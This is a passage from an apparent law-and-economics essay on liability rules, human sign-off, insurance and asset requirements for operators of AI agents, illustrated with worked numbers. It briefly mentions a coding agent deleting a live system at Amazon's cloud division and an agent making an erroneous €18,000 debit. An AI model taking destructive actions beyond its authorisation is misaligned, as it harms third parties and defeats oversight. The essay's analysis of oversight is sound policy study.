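An agent also makes new activity worthwhile. Suppose she could now collect small debts that she used to write off, each worth $3 to her, with the same risk to strangers as her other transactions. Under negligence, she has the agent collect them all without supervision. Under strict liability for everything, if she always pays for the harm, even the cheapest way to collect a debt costs her $4.50 ($2 for the check and $2.50 for the errors it misses), so she doesn't collect them. Under conditional strict liability, she pays $2 to check and approve each collection, although each still leaves strangers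 with an expected loss of $2.50. Conditional strict liability is still a negligence rule for supervised work, so it doesn't limit how much of that work she takes on.

Sign-off can count as care or as activity level, depending on what courts examine. In aviation, supervision counts as care. According to *Liability for Robots* (2021), American pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it if the flight becomes unsafe, and airlines rather than manufacturers are liable for the harm autopilots cause. The paper adds that switching on a car's autonomous mode could itself be negligent in some conditions.

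If courts treated approval of payments in the same way, negligence liability would give operators a reason to keep sign-off wherever it prevents more harm than it costs. In the invoice example, though, a judge would have to find that a $2 check prevents $2.50 of harm, and a small mistake in either figure would reverse the verdict. A victim might also have to prove that the approver would have noticed the error. The operator would then pay only for errors that sign-off would have prevented, so she would have no more reason to keep it than under strict liability for all errors.

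Courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to unsupervised agents, partly because they reserve it for uncommon activities and such agents are becoming common. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this restriction is wrong. As more firms let agents handle payments, the agents do more harm in total but become less likely to qualify for strict liability. Even if courts dropped the restriction, they might not consider a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss dangerous enough for strict liability.

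### Two economic models of robots

The algebra so far treats the agent's quality as fixed. Two economic models also cover how liability affects the companies that build robots, and both apply to software as well as machines.

Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a robot with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. A single company makes the robot and decides how much to spend on research that widens the range of conditions in which the robot can run itself. In those conditions, the company can reduce accidents through maintenance such as software updates. In all others, the user takes over and can reduce accidents by being careful. The law can apply either negligence or strict liability to each mode, which gives four combinations. Langlais and Li assume that courts know the right standard of care, damages cover the whole harm, and preventing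 accidents is cheaper in the autonomous mode.

Maintenance and care are efficient under all four combinations of liability rules, as in Shavell's analysis, but the combinations differ in how many robots the company sells and how much it spends on research. The company's incentive to extend the autonomous mode depends partly on the difference between what users pay for accidents when they are in control and what the company pays when the robot is in control. For a given number of robots sold, this part of the incentive is weakest when negligence applies to the human-driven mode and strict liability applies to the autonomous mode.

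That combination is the closest to conditional strict liability, and it suggests that treating the two modes differently can slow the spread of automation. In the model, however, the manufacturer is liable for the autonomous mode, whereas under conditional strict liability the operator would be.

Slower automation isn't necessarily better, and Langlais and Li find no combination of liability rules that is generally best for society. Moving users from negligence to strict liability reduces both sales and research while few people own robots, but increases both once the market is large. The one arrangement they describe that reaches the ideal requires strict liability for both modes, a regulator who sets the number of robots sold, and a company that can charge each buyer the most they would pay.

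The model leaves out the landscaper's decision. Conditions such as weather or traffic determine whether the robot or a person is in control, and courts can check those conditions afterwards, so no user is tempted to leave the robot alone when a person should take over. The model also depends on a company that sells and maintains the robot. When someone downloads an AI model for free, there is no price that could rise to reflect the developer's liability, and the developer can't make them install an update.

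*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) models an operator who chooses both how careful to be and how much to use the robot. Under its proposed rule, a careless operator pays for the harm. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. The manufacturer pays only when neither was careless, so the rule doesn't address operators who can't afford to pay.

Operators and victims then take the right amount of care, and manufacturers invest in research until another dollar of it would prevent less than a dollar of harm. But careful operators expect to pay nothing, so they use the robot too much, the problem Shavell identified.

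Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer record how much each operator uses the robot and charge a fee equal to the expected harm. If the manufacturer in the invoice example could do this, and could also tell which transactions had been approved, it would charge $2.50 for an approved transaction and $5 for an unapproved one. The operator would then keep the $2 sign-off, because it would reduce the fee by $2.50.

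The developer of a downloaded model can't meter its use, so it can't charge a usage fee. Guerra and colleagues write that without such a fee, liability for accidents that are nobody's fault can give operators the right incentive to limit use or manufacturers the right incentive to invest in research, but not both. They prefer to hold manufacturers liable, mainly because a manufacturer can pass the cost on to operators through prices, while operators can't easily push manufacturers to improve safety. A developer that gives its model away can't pass on the cost this way. That strengthens the case for making the operator of a local agent liable, although developers would then feel less pressure to make their models safer.

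Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that need no human involvement because they reason that an operator without control has no incentives worth analyzing. This leaves out the operator's earlier decision to give up control, which matters here. The landscaper had no control over the €18,000 debit when it went out because she had already chosen to give it up.

They also leave risk aversion for future research. Risk aversion could lead owners to keep sign-off, because an uninsured owner who would struggle to find $5,000 may pay more than $2.50 to avoid an expected loss of $2.50.

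### Would a rule that favors sign-off be wasteful?

If the aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, there is a strong objection to favoring sign-off at all. An operator who is strictly liable for all harm, and always pays for it, will keep a human approver only if the harm he prevents exceeds his cost. This rule is neutral between people and machines, and the operator is right to remove an approver who adds nothing.

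Conditional strict liability and doubled damages both lead the firm to keep some approvers who cost more than they save. Suppose a check takes six minutes and costs $4, but still prevents only $2.50 of harm, with everything else as in the original example. The firm drops the check under strict liability for everything, but keeps it under the other two rules, wasting $1.50 on every transaction. Under either of those two rules, the firm would pay up to $5 for the approver's signature even if he caught no errors, which is a strong incentive to keep sign-off as a formality.

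Liability rules that favor human work could also make accidents more common. Suppose a bookkeeper working by hand with reasonable care makes a harmful error in 0.3% of transactions, while an unsupervised agent does so in 0.1%. If her firm is liable only for negligence when she does the work, but strictly liable when the agent does it, the firm has a reason to give her the work even though she makes three times as many harmful errors.

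One possible reply is that operators don't always pay. When q is 0.5, strict liability for everything makes the $2 check worth only $1.25 to the firm, so the firm drops it even though it prevents $2.50 of harm. At the same q, conditional strict liability makes the check worth $2.50 to the firm, which equals the harm it prevents. Doubled damages do the same when q is one-third. Each rule favors sign-off too much when q is above that rule's value and too little when q is below it.

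But that reply doesn't justify treating supervised and unsupervised actions differently. If operators pay only half the time, a legislature could double the damages for all harmful errors, whether or not anyone approved the action. The check would then be worth $2.50 to the firm, which would still have no reason to keep an approver who catches nothing.

A narrower version of conditional strict liability would avoid much of the waste. The operator of an unsupervised agent could escape liability by proving that a careful person would have missed the error too. She would then pay only for errors that sign-off would have prevented. But the proof would often be guesswork, as in the dispute between the landscaper and the bakery.

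### The value of keeping people who know the work

Pasquale replies instead that accident costs aren't the only costs that matter. He doesn't think the law can be neutral about new technology, because liability rules help create the market for it and make some futures more likely than others. In his Brookings commentary, he argues that the economic analysis of law should also consider effects on the labor market, the training of new professionals, and how widely expertise is spread.

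A hospital that replaces its anesthesiologists with a machine saves their salaries, but it may also eliminate the posts where younger doctors would have learned the work. Pasquale wants a skilled person with "some experience, flexibility, and creativity" available if the machine fails in an unusual case. He also expects such people to notice faults and suggest improvements. Other hospitals and future patients share these benefits, so the hospital has too little reason to pay for them.

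Pasquale also warns against judging a machine by its average record. A diagnostic system might outperform doctors overall and still fail patients from groups its training data underrepresent. Under negligence, the vendor could defend itself by showing that the system met the standard of the doctors it replaced. Under strict liability, the vendor would have to pay those patients, which gives it a reason to find better data. This supports strict liability for automated decisions, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each one. Pasquale accepts that strict liability may be too harsh where doctors are scarce, since patients there might get no treatment without the automated system.

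His main argument fits easily into the algebra. Let e be the value to other people of keeping someone involved in one more action. Sign-off is then worth its cost to society when

s < h·(p0 − p1) + e.

If the operator always pays, conditional strict liability in effect sets e at h·p1, the harm that remains despite sign-off. Doubled damages set it at h·p0, the harm without sign-off. In the original invoice example, these amounts are $2.50 and $5 a transaction. Pasquale's argument would justify either rule if keeping people involved were worth about that rule's amount to others, but there is no reason to expect that value to match either amount.

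Expected damages also fall as agents improve. If errors become ten times rarer, the two figures fall to 25 and 50 cents. The value of having skilled people in reserve need not fall, and it could rise as fewer people practice the work. A fixed charge on each unsupervised action, or a subsidy for training and employing people, would therefore suit Pasquale's purpose better than damages.

The size of e depends on the work. An accounting firm whose trainees learn by checking entries produces skilled accountants whom other firms can later hire. The landscaper's half hour with her invoices mostly teaches her who owes her money, which she already has every reason to value herself.

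Pasquale proposes state relief for vendors of machines with good records. If that relief were extended to operators, they would pay little or nothing for unsupervised errors, and liability would give them almost no reason to keep a person approving the agent's actions.

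## Would the sign-off be more than a formality?

Under conditional strict liability, sign-off brings a legal benefit even if the approver catches nothing, so the landscaper could get that benefit by clicking "approve" the moment each payment appears. A legislature would therefore have to define sign-off in a way that a court could check months later. How hard that is depends on how people respond to repeated approval requests from a machine that is nearly always right.

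### How well people check a machine's work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, a user has to keep the agent's plan in mind, know what it has already done and foresee what the next step might cause. Most people take shortcuts instead. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that a coding agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes the tests. Over time, users also lose practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for the rare cases that need them as the system does more of the work.

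This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and part of its evidence is programmers' accounts of their own boredom. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that sign-off is a formality either. If an agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 transactions, an owner who catches every error still approves 99.9% of them.

Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, have had mixed results. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it rather than take a clearly marked safe route. But an owner reading invoices at her desk has more time to decide than someone who thinks the building is on fire. Research on professionals is less alarming. Obidzinski and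 Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, cite one study in which managers relied too much on AI advice, another in which radiologists used it too little, and a third in which child-protection workers changed their decisions after seeing an algorithm's risk score but showed no significant bias for or against it.

Speed is a separate problem. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents work so fast and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail. Companies instead rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An employee who spends three minutes on each action can review 160 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agent takes 5,000 actions a day would need more than 30 reviewers. The landscaper can easily review the roughly ten transactions her agent makes each day.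 Liability also handles this problem better than a ban on unsupervised agents would, because a firm that can't keep up may still run its agent and pay for the harm.

### Four ways to define sign-off

Suppose again that the landscaper's time is worth $40 an hour and that her agent makes 200 transactions a month.

**Approval of each action** costs her $400 a month at three minutes a check. It also leaves the clearest record, since every transaction has an approver and a time. If her bank asks her to confirm each payment on her phone, she can't alter that record. But a court can't tell from it whether she read what she confirmed. If the approval prompt is on her own computer, she can have a second program click the button.

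**Approval of batches** is one remedy that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all of it for review. If the landscaper can review a day's ten transactions in ten minutes, her cost falls to about $133 a month. She may also notice more, because an €18,000 debit stands out in a list of €400 invoices. This counts as sign-off only if the agent holds everything back until she has reviewed it, which is easy with payments and impossible in a live negotiation. A court could see when she approved a batch, but not which lines she read. She could also approve 300 transactions with one click, so a statute would have to limit the size of a batch.

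**Approval above a value threshold** reserves her attention for the transactions that could do the most damage. If one transaction in ten exceeds the threshold, she spends $40 a month. A court can check her compliance with little more than the bank statement and a list of approvals. She could split a large payment into several small ones, but a statute could count all payments to the same recipient within a week as one. Harm that involves no payment is harder to cover, as when a coding agent deleted a live system at Amazon's cloud division. The rule would therefore also need a list of actions that always require approval, such as deleting records or changing access rights. Everything below the threshold would remain unsupervised, and the operator would be strictly liable for it.

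**Monitoring with power to stop** lets each action take effect while a person watches. This isn't sign-off as defined so far, though companies would surely ask for it to count. Having someone watch throughout the working day costs the landscaper about $6,400 a month. An owner could avoid that cost by leaving the monitoring window open while she does something else, and a court would struggle to tell the difference. People are also bad at monitoring. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Monitoring would have done little for the bakery, because its wage payments could bounce before anyone reversed the debit. Delaying each payment by a few hours would help, but then the owner's silence would count as approval.

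For a small firm, the threshold with a list of sensitive actions looks like the best of the four. It produces few enough approval requests that the owner might read them, and outsiders hold much of the evidence.

### What liability does to the approver's effort

Whether the owner reads them also depends on what she stands to lose. Obidzinski and Oytana model a company that sells an AI system for advice and a user who makes decisions with it. Wrong decisions harm a third party. In one of their examples, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and a doctor can make an effort to find out whether treatment would benefit him if he is. If she learns that it wouldn't, she doesn't treat him, which protects some of the patients whom the AI has wrongly declared ill.

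Let a be the probability that the AI is right, c the harm from treating a healthy patient, and w the chance that treatment would be useless even to someone who is ill. Let e, which rises with the doctor's effort, be the chance that she finds this out. When the AI reports an illness, the expected harm is

(1 − a)·(1 − e·w)·c.

Raising e therefore prevents harm at a rate of (1 − a)·w·c. But the doctor bears only a share α of the damages, and she believes that the AI's accuracy is â. The benefit she sees is

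α·(1 − â)·w·c.

The two are equal if she bears all the damages (α = 1) and judges the AI correctly (â = a). Full user liability then gives the best possible result. She puts in the right amount of effort, and the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy, because the extra she will pay for a better AI equals what it saves her in damages and effort.

Now suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but she thinks it is right 98%. She expects errors in 2% of cases instead of 10%, so she sees only a fifth of the benefit of checking, even if she is fully liable. The manufacturer also invests too much in improving the AI if buyers overestimate how much an improvement adds to accuracy, and too little if they underestimate it.

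Making the manufacturer pay part of the damages can help, because it then bears some of the cost of the AI's actual errors. A manufacturer that was investing too much in accuracy cuts back, and users check more because they know the AI is less accurate. But users also pay a smaller share of the damages, which gives them less reason to check, so sharing liability is better only if the gains outweigh that loss. If the manufacturer was investing too little, sharing could even reduce accuracy further, because users check a more accurate AI less and the manufacturer now pays for some of the errors they miss.

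The argument for sharing is hard to apply to local agents, because Obidzinski and Oytana assume a manufacturer that charges for its product and two parties who can both pay damages. Their argument about effort applies more directly. They assume that nobody can observe how hard the user thinks, so a court can't find her negligent for thinking too little, and she makes no effort if she bears none of the damages.

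That is a serious problem for conditional strict liability, which falls back on negligence once someone has approved an action. In the invoice example from the previous section, a three-minute check costs the firm $2 and cuts the expected harm per transaction from $5 to $2.50. A three-second click costs about 3 cents and prevents no harm. If a court can't tell the check from the click and the firm always pays what it owes, its average cost per transaction is as follows:

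| Rule | No approval | Three-second click | Three-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for everything | $5.00 | $5.03 | $4.50 |
| Conditional strict liability | $5.00 | $0.03 | $2.00 |
| Doubled damages for unsupervised actions | $10.00 | $5.03 | $4.50 |

Under conditional strict liability, approving without checking is by far the cheapest choice for the firm. The other two rules favor a real check, because the firm still pays for the errors its approver misses.

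### The approver as a shield

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) show in *Humans in the Loop* that American law already gives companies in other fields several reasons to put a person into an automated process. Software that advises a doctor generally doesn't count as a medical device if the doctor can review the reasons for its recommendation, so its maker avoids a costly approval process. The statute requires only that the maker intend the doctor to review the advice. Public agencies have a similar incentive, because courts have struck down automated decisions for lack of due process, and involving a person makes such challenges harder.

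Liability also leads developers to prefer products that leave the final decision to a doctor, because a doctor who follows a program's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer. IDx-DR is one of the few systems that make a diagnosis on their own, and its developer carries malpractice insurance for that reason. Crootof and colleagues point out that none of these incentives requires the person to be good at catching errors.

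The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person beside a machine absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its builders. Htin gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

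*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains how companies create this protection through contracts and manuals. Tesla's manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at any moment, even when they use Full Self-Driving. When drivers or their families sued over crashes, Tesla blamed the drivers, and up to 2024 it had defeated most of the claims. The publisher of an agent program could do the same by requiring users, in the license, to review every action. The landscaper would then find it harder to recover anything from the publisher, whether she had clicked through the prompts or switched them off.

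Under conditional strict liability, a sign-off would also help protect the landscaper herself from the victim's claim. Even if she clicked "approve" without looking, the bakery would bear the loss unless it could prove that she was careless. If an employee clicked for her, he might also lose his job over an error that he had no realistic chance of catching.

Crootof and colleagues would allow people a role in automated decisions, but they want legislators to decide what that role is and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. A person who is there to catch errors needs time and information, but being slow is enough if the purpose is to slow the system down. They note that regulators could rein in high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of individual trades. The person may also be there just to preserve a job, which they call the "warm body" role. A three-second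 click is too quick to catch errors or slow anything down, and it provides almost no work.

### The European rule on automated decisions

The problem of token approvers has already arisen under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. A company that adds a person to the process may escape the restriction, just as an operator would escape strict liability under the conditional rule.

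Scholars disagree about how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. According to Crootof and colleagues, some read "solely" literally, so that even nominal involvement is enough. Kaminski, a co-author, is among those who reject this reading. She relies on guidelines from European data-protection authorities, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

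In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The process therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee at the lender makes the final decision but rarely departs from the score.

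The landscaper would meet part of the European test easily, because she has authority over her own bank account and knows her customers well. She can consider the relevant data only if the software shows it to her, for example by displaying the customer's name beside the unpaid invoice instead of just "Approve debit 4 of 10?" The hardest part would be showing that she influences the results. In the invoice example, a careful approver stops one harmful error in every 2,000 transactions. At ten transactions a day, she would refuse about one every ten months, so for most of a year her record would look the same as that of someone who approves everything without reading it.

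### Making the operator prove it

One way to keep sign-off from becoming a formality is to treat every harmful action as unsupervised unless the operator proves otherwise. To qualify for the lighter liability rule, the operator would have to show that a person with the authority to refuse saw the relevant facts and had time to consider them. This puts the burden of proof on the party who holds the records, and it removes the incentive to keep none.

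With the figures in the table, courts would need to reject only about two in five of the empty approvals that lead to claims to make a real check cheaper than an empty one. This assumes they never reject a real check by mistake. If they often do, operators have less reason to check carefully.

The harmful transaction alone will rarely prove that the reviewer was careless. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a single decision seldom shows that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, and that re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be too slow and expensive for most cases. They expect courts to depend on experts who study the records, including when the reviewer made each decision. They also warn that the right answer is often disputed, for instance when a company uses AI to select job applicants. Payments are easier to judge, since nobody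 doubts that the bakery owed the landscaper nothing.

A log of 200 approvals at two seconds each would be strong evidence that the sign-off was a formality. Spending a minute on each would be much weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times and refusals, but acknowledge that people adjust their behaviour to a measure once they know about it. They also warn that employers could use the data to monitor their staff for other purposes.

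A test with planted errors is harder to fake. The software occasionally proposes a deliberately wrong payment and records whether the approver stops it. One test a week would provide about 50 results a year, far more than genuine errors would. But an outsider would have to run the test, because the landscaper would know where the errors were if she planted them herself. The privacy of her computer, which made a liability rule attractive in the first place, makes that harder.

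Mitchell and colleagues also list a technique in which the reviewer records her own view before she sees the machine's. The landscaper could type in who owes her money and how much, and the program would release a debit only if her entry matched the agent's. This would probably have protected the bakery, because the names would not have matched. It would take longer than a click, and she might resent it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

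Htin would put duties on both operators and developers. An operator that makes someone responsible for a system would be negligent unless it designed the work around what people can do and trained that person for the system's failures. A developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognized safety standard. The first duty would fit conditional strict liability, since a firm that gives one clerk 5,000 approvals a day could not claim the lighter rule. The second could create a different formality, because developers could assemble paperwork instead of making their products safer. Htin also notes that some AI systems find patterns no person can see, such as faint signs of a tumor in a scan. Even a careful reviewer can't verify those results directly, so her approval shouldn't reduce anyone's liability.

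A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by choosing doubled damages for unsupervised actions instead. The approver would then have her own reason to check the action, and a court would only have to establish that she approved it before it took effect. But this advantage depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If harmful errors become ten times rarer, clicking "approve" without checking costs the firm 53 cents per transaction, including damages, while a three-minute check costs $2.25 and skipping approval costs $1. The firm would therefore keep the approval step but not the check.

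## Does compulsory insurance deter operators who cannot pay?

In the examples so far, the operator could pay for the harm. The landscaper can probably pay the bakery €6,000. But suppose she also lets her agent adjust customers' sprinkler systems over the internet. One weekend it leaves a valve open, and the water ruins $1 million worth of scanners in the basement of the clinic next door. Her firm owns two used trucks, some mowers and a little cash, worth $20,000 in all. It is a limited company, so the clinic can't normally claim her house. The clinic will recover at most $20,000, however strict the liability rule is.

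### What a small firm stands to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects people's behavior before an accident happens. Someone who owns $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Let p be the chance of an accident in a given year, h the harm it does and A the operator's assets. The risk costs society p·h a year on average, but the operator weighs only

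p·min(h, A),

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

If the chance of the flood is 1 in 10,000 a year, the agent costs the neighbors $100 a year on average. The landscaper expects to pay only $2 of that, so she will run the agent on the sprinklers even if it is worth just $50 a year to her, half of what it costs the neighbors. She also has almost no reason to supervise it. If approving each change to the sprinklers halved the risk, it would prevent $50 of harm a year but save her firm only $1.

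A lack of assets also changes how the three liability rules compare. The table shows what a year of sign-off is worth to firms of different sizes, assuming sign-off halves the flood risk and victims always sue.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability for everything | Conditional strict liability | Doubled damages for unsupervised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| $500,000 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
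| $2 million | $50 | $100 | $150 |

Doubled damages gave a solvent firm the strongest reason to keep sign-off. A firm that can't pay $1 million loses the same amount whether the court awards $1 million or $2 million, so doubling gives the two smaller firms no extra reason to keep it. Conditional strict liability does somewhat better, because sign-off ends the firm's liability instead of halving the chance of it. Shavell makes the same point about taking care under negligence. But the landscaper's $2 a year buys only three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour.

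She could insure voluntarily, as people who dislike risk often do, but Shavell shows why those with few assets tend not to. Even if an insurer charged only the average cost of claims, covering the flood would cost her $100 a year, and $98 of that would pay for losses her firm would never have borne. Below a certain level of assets, even cautious people are better off without insurance. The firms that leave victims with the largest unpaid losses are therefore the least likely to buy insurance unless the law requires it.

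### How a premium deters

Suppose the law now requires the landscaper to carry $1 million of liability insurance before she connects the agent to anyone's sprinklers, and makes her strictly liable for everything the agent does. Her insurer adds 30% to expected claims to cover its costs and profit. Her annual premium is then $130 if she runs the agent unsupervised, or $65 if the insurer knows that she approves each change.

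With compulsory insurance, the operator pays a premium for harm whose cost she could previously ignore. Running the agent no longer makes sense if it is worth only $50 a year to her. Sign-off now saves her $65 a year instead of $1. This is more than the $50 of harm it prevents because the insurer's 30% markup shrinks along with the claims.

A $65 discount is still small compared with the value of the landscaper's time. In the invoice example, approving every transaction cost about $5,000 a year, and approving only the large and sensitive ones cost $480. If either kind of approval halved the flood risk, the yearly chance of a flood would have to be much higher for the discount alone to cover the cost, at about 1 in 130 for full approvals and 1 in 1,350 for the cheaper kind. Insurance makes the landscaper pay for the risk she creates, but if that risk is small, she will pay little for it.

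The discount also depends on whether the insurer can tell supervised agents from unsupervised ones. Suppose it can't, and half its customers run each kind. Expected claims then average $75 a customer, so everyone pays $97.50, and an owner who approves every change pays the same as one who approves none. If the careful owners notice this and stop approving changes, expected claims rise to $100 a customer and everyone's premium rises to $130.

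In that case, compulsory insurance makes supervision less attractive, because without insurance the landscaper would have her own $20,000 to lose. This moral hazard is trivial for her, since the incentive that insurance removes is worth $1 a year, compared with $25 for a firm with $500,000. Shavell concludes that if everyone must buy full cover and insurers can't observe care, people will take no care. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would weaken deterrence.

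Even if the insurer knows nothing about how its customers behave, the premium still affects whether they run an agent at all. Someone who has to pay $97.50 a year to run one will think harder about it than someone who faces an expected cost of $2. An insurer that can see only whether a firm has an agent can therefore reduce the number of agents, but it can't raise the share that people supervise.

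Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, which leaves the customer to pay the first part of any loss, but it can't exceed what she is able to pay. With a $10,000 deductible, halving the flood risk would save the landscaper 50 cents a year. A small firm's deductible does least to encourage care when losses are rare and very large, so the insurer has to rely on the premium and policy conditions.

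Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions they can verify cheaply, such as a safety device, and to have more trouble verifying behavior. In his example, an electric utility worth $200 million has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. The insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, so the utility may spend less on training than it would if its own $200 million were at risk. Human sign-off involves both a device and behavior. An insurer could check that a sprinkler controller refuses any command its owner hasn't confirmed on her phone, but not whether she reads the command before confirming it.

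### Requiring assets instead

A legislature could instead set a *minimum-asset requirement*, which would allow only people with enough money of their own to run such agents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this approach with compulsory insurance.

The asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, and it creates no moral hazard, since those who qualify still risk their own money. But it also excludes some people whose agents would do more good than harm. If the landscaper gains $500 a year from an agent that does $100 of expected harm, everyone is better off if she runs it and pays for the risk. Requiring her to own $1 million would stop her, whereas she could pay a $130 premium and still come out ahead. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm an accident could cause.

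If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement. Someone who owns $100,000 and might cause $1 million of harm cuts his own expected loss by $100 if he lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, the same precaution lowers his premium by $500. An asset requirement does not make the people who meet it more careful.

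If insurers can't observe care, either approach may be better. One of Shavell's examples, put in dollars, shows how insurance can be the worse one. Some people own $20,000 and others own $50,000, and an activity worth at most $13,000 to any of them might cause $100,000 of harm. A precaution that costs $2,490 cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. The activity is worthwhile for society only if people take the precaution, because without it the expected harm is $15,000.

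A person with $50,000 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by $2,500, slightly more than it costs. A person with $20,000 would save only $1,000, so they don't take it. Requiring assets of $50,000 therefore admits exactly the people who will be careful. If an insurance duty replaces that requirement, it must demand more than about $86,700 in combined cover and assets to deter the poorer people. The richer people then have to buy some cover too, and after paying the premium they have less than $46,340 left to lose. The precaution now saves them less than it costs, so they stop taking it.

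The problem here is the premium, which leaves people with less to lose. A $130 premium would barely reduce the landscaper's $20,000, so the familiar kind of moral hazard matters more for her. In a 2019 theoretical article, Kim and Koh extended Shavell's comparison to injurers who can limit the size of the harm. In their analysis, asset requirements may generally work better where people mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance where they mainly control how bad it gets. Sign-off mostly affects likelihood. A cap on what the agent may spend, or on how long it may leave a valve open, affects severity and is much easier for an insurer to check.

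Requiring $1 million in assets would nearly ban local agents for everyone except large companies and the wealthy. Shavell notes that owners can also shield assets from liability, so a firm that once qualified might have little left a few months later. Most of the statutes he examined let people meet the requirement with insurance, assets or a combination, which would suit a market that includes both small landscapers and large logistics companies.

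Legislators probably adopt insurance duties mainly so that victims get paid, and the clinic would prefer an insured landscaper whether or not the policy made her more careful. Shavell thinks deterrence is the better justification, because courts are an expensive way to deliver compensation. He cites a survey of the American injury-law system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. It therefore matters whether compulsory cover has reduced harm anywhere.

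### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence on firms that can't pay comes from the oil and gas industry. UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* explains that many American wells are run by small companies, often with only one or a few wells each. If a well contaminates the groundwater, such a company can go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to the state.

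In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to obtain financial backing for environmental costs they could not cover themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the rule's effects. Insurers based their prices on a company's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019). If small drillers had previously relied on bankruptcy to avoid these costs, the rule should have affected them much more than large ones.

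Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. The comparison covers the two years before and after June 2001. Large drillers worked in the same state under the same inspectors, so a general change in enforcement or oil prices is a less likely explanation, although such a change could still have affected small firms more.

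Better practice explains only part of the improvement. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. In a 2014 draft of the study, Boomhower estimated that about 6% of producers left immediately and that oil output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of the firms that stayed. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The rest was high-cost production, some of which may have done more harm than it was worth.

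A similar rule for local agents might therefore reduce harm without bringing back much human sign-off. Some small firms would stop using agents, and others would buy the service from a larger company that can insure more cheaply. This could be good for their neighbors, but it would not mean that anyone was approving the agents' actions.

The Texas rule also differs legally from ordinary liability insurance because drillers typically comply by posting a bond. If a driller fails to clean up, the company that issued the bond pays the state up to a fixed amount and can then reclaim the money from the driller. The driller can therefore still lose its own assets, so the bond creates less moral hazard than a policy that absorbs the loss. A legislature that wanted the Texas result for AI agents might do better to require a bond than a policy like car insurance.

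Even with the bonds, many owners still leave the state to pay. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas has more than 150,000 inactive wells, and that nearly 8,900 of them have no established owner because the company is bankrupt or no longer exists. At least eight of these orphan wells burst with brine between October 2024 and May 2025. The figures don't show how many orphan wells there would have been without the 2001 rule.

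One reason may be that owners sell their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of transfers of American wells between 1992 and 2023. Owners sell wells more often as revenue declines, and low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms. The new owners produce about as much oil from them in later years but are less likely to plug the wells. Some of these sales may transfer old wells to specialists. Others let a company with money pass a future liability to one without it. A business could do much the same by moving its riskiest agent into a subsidiary.

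### Fuel tanks and cars

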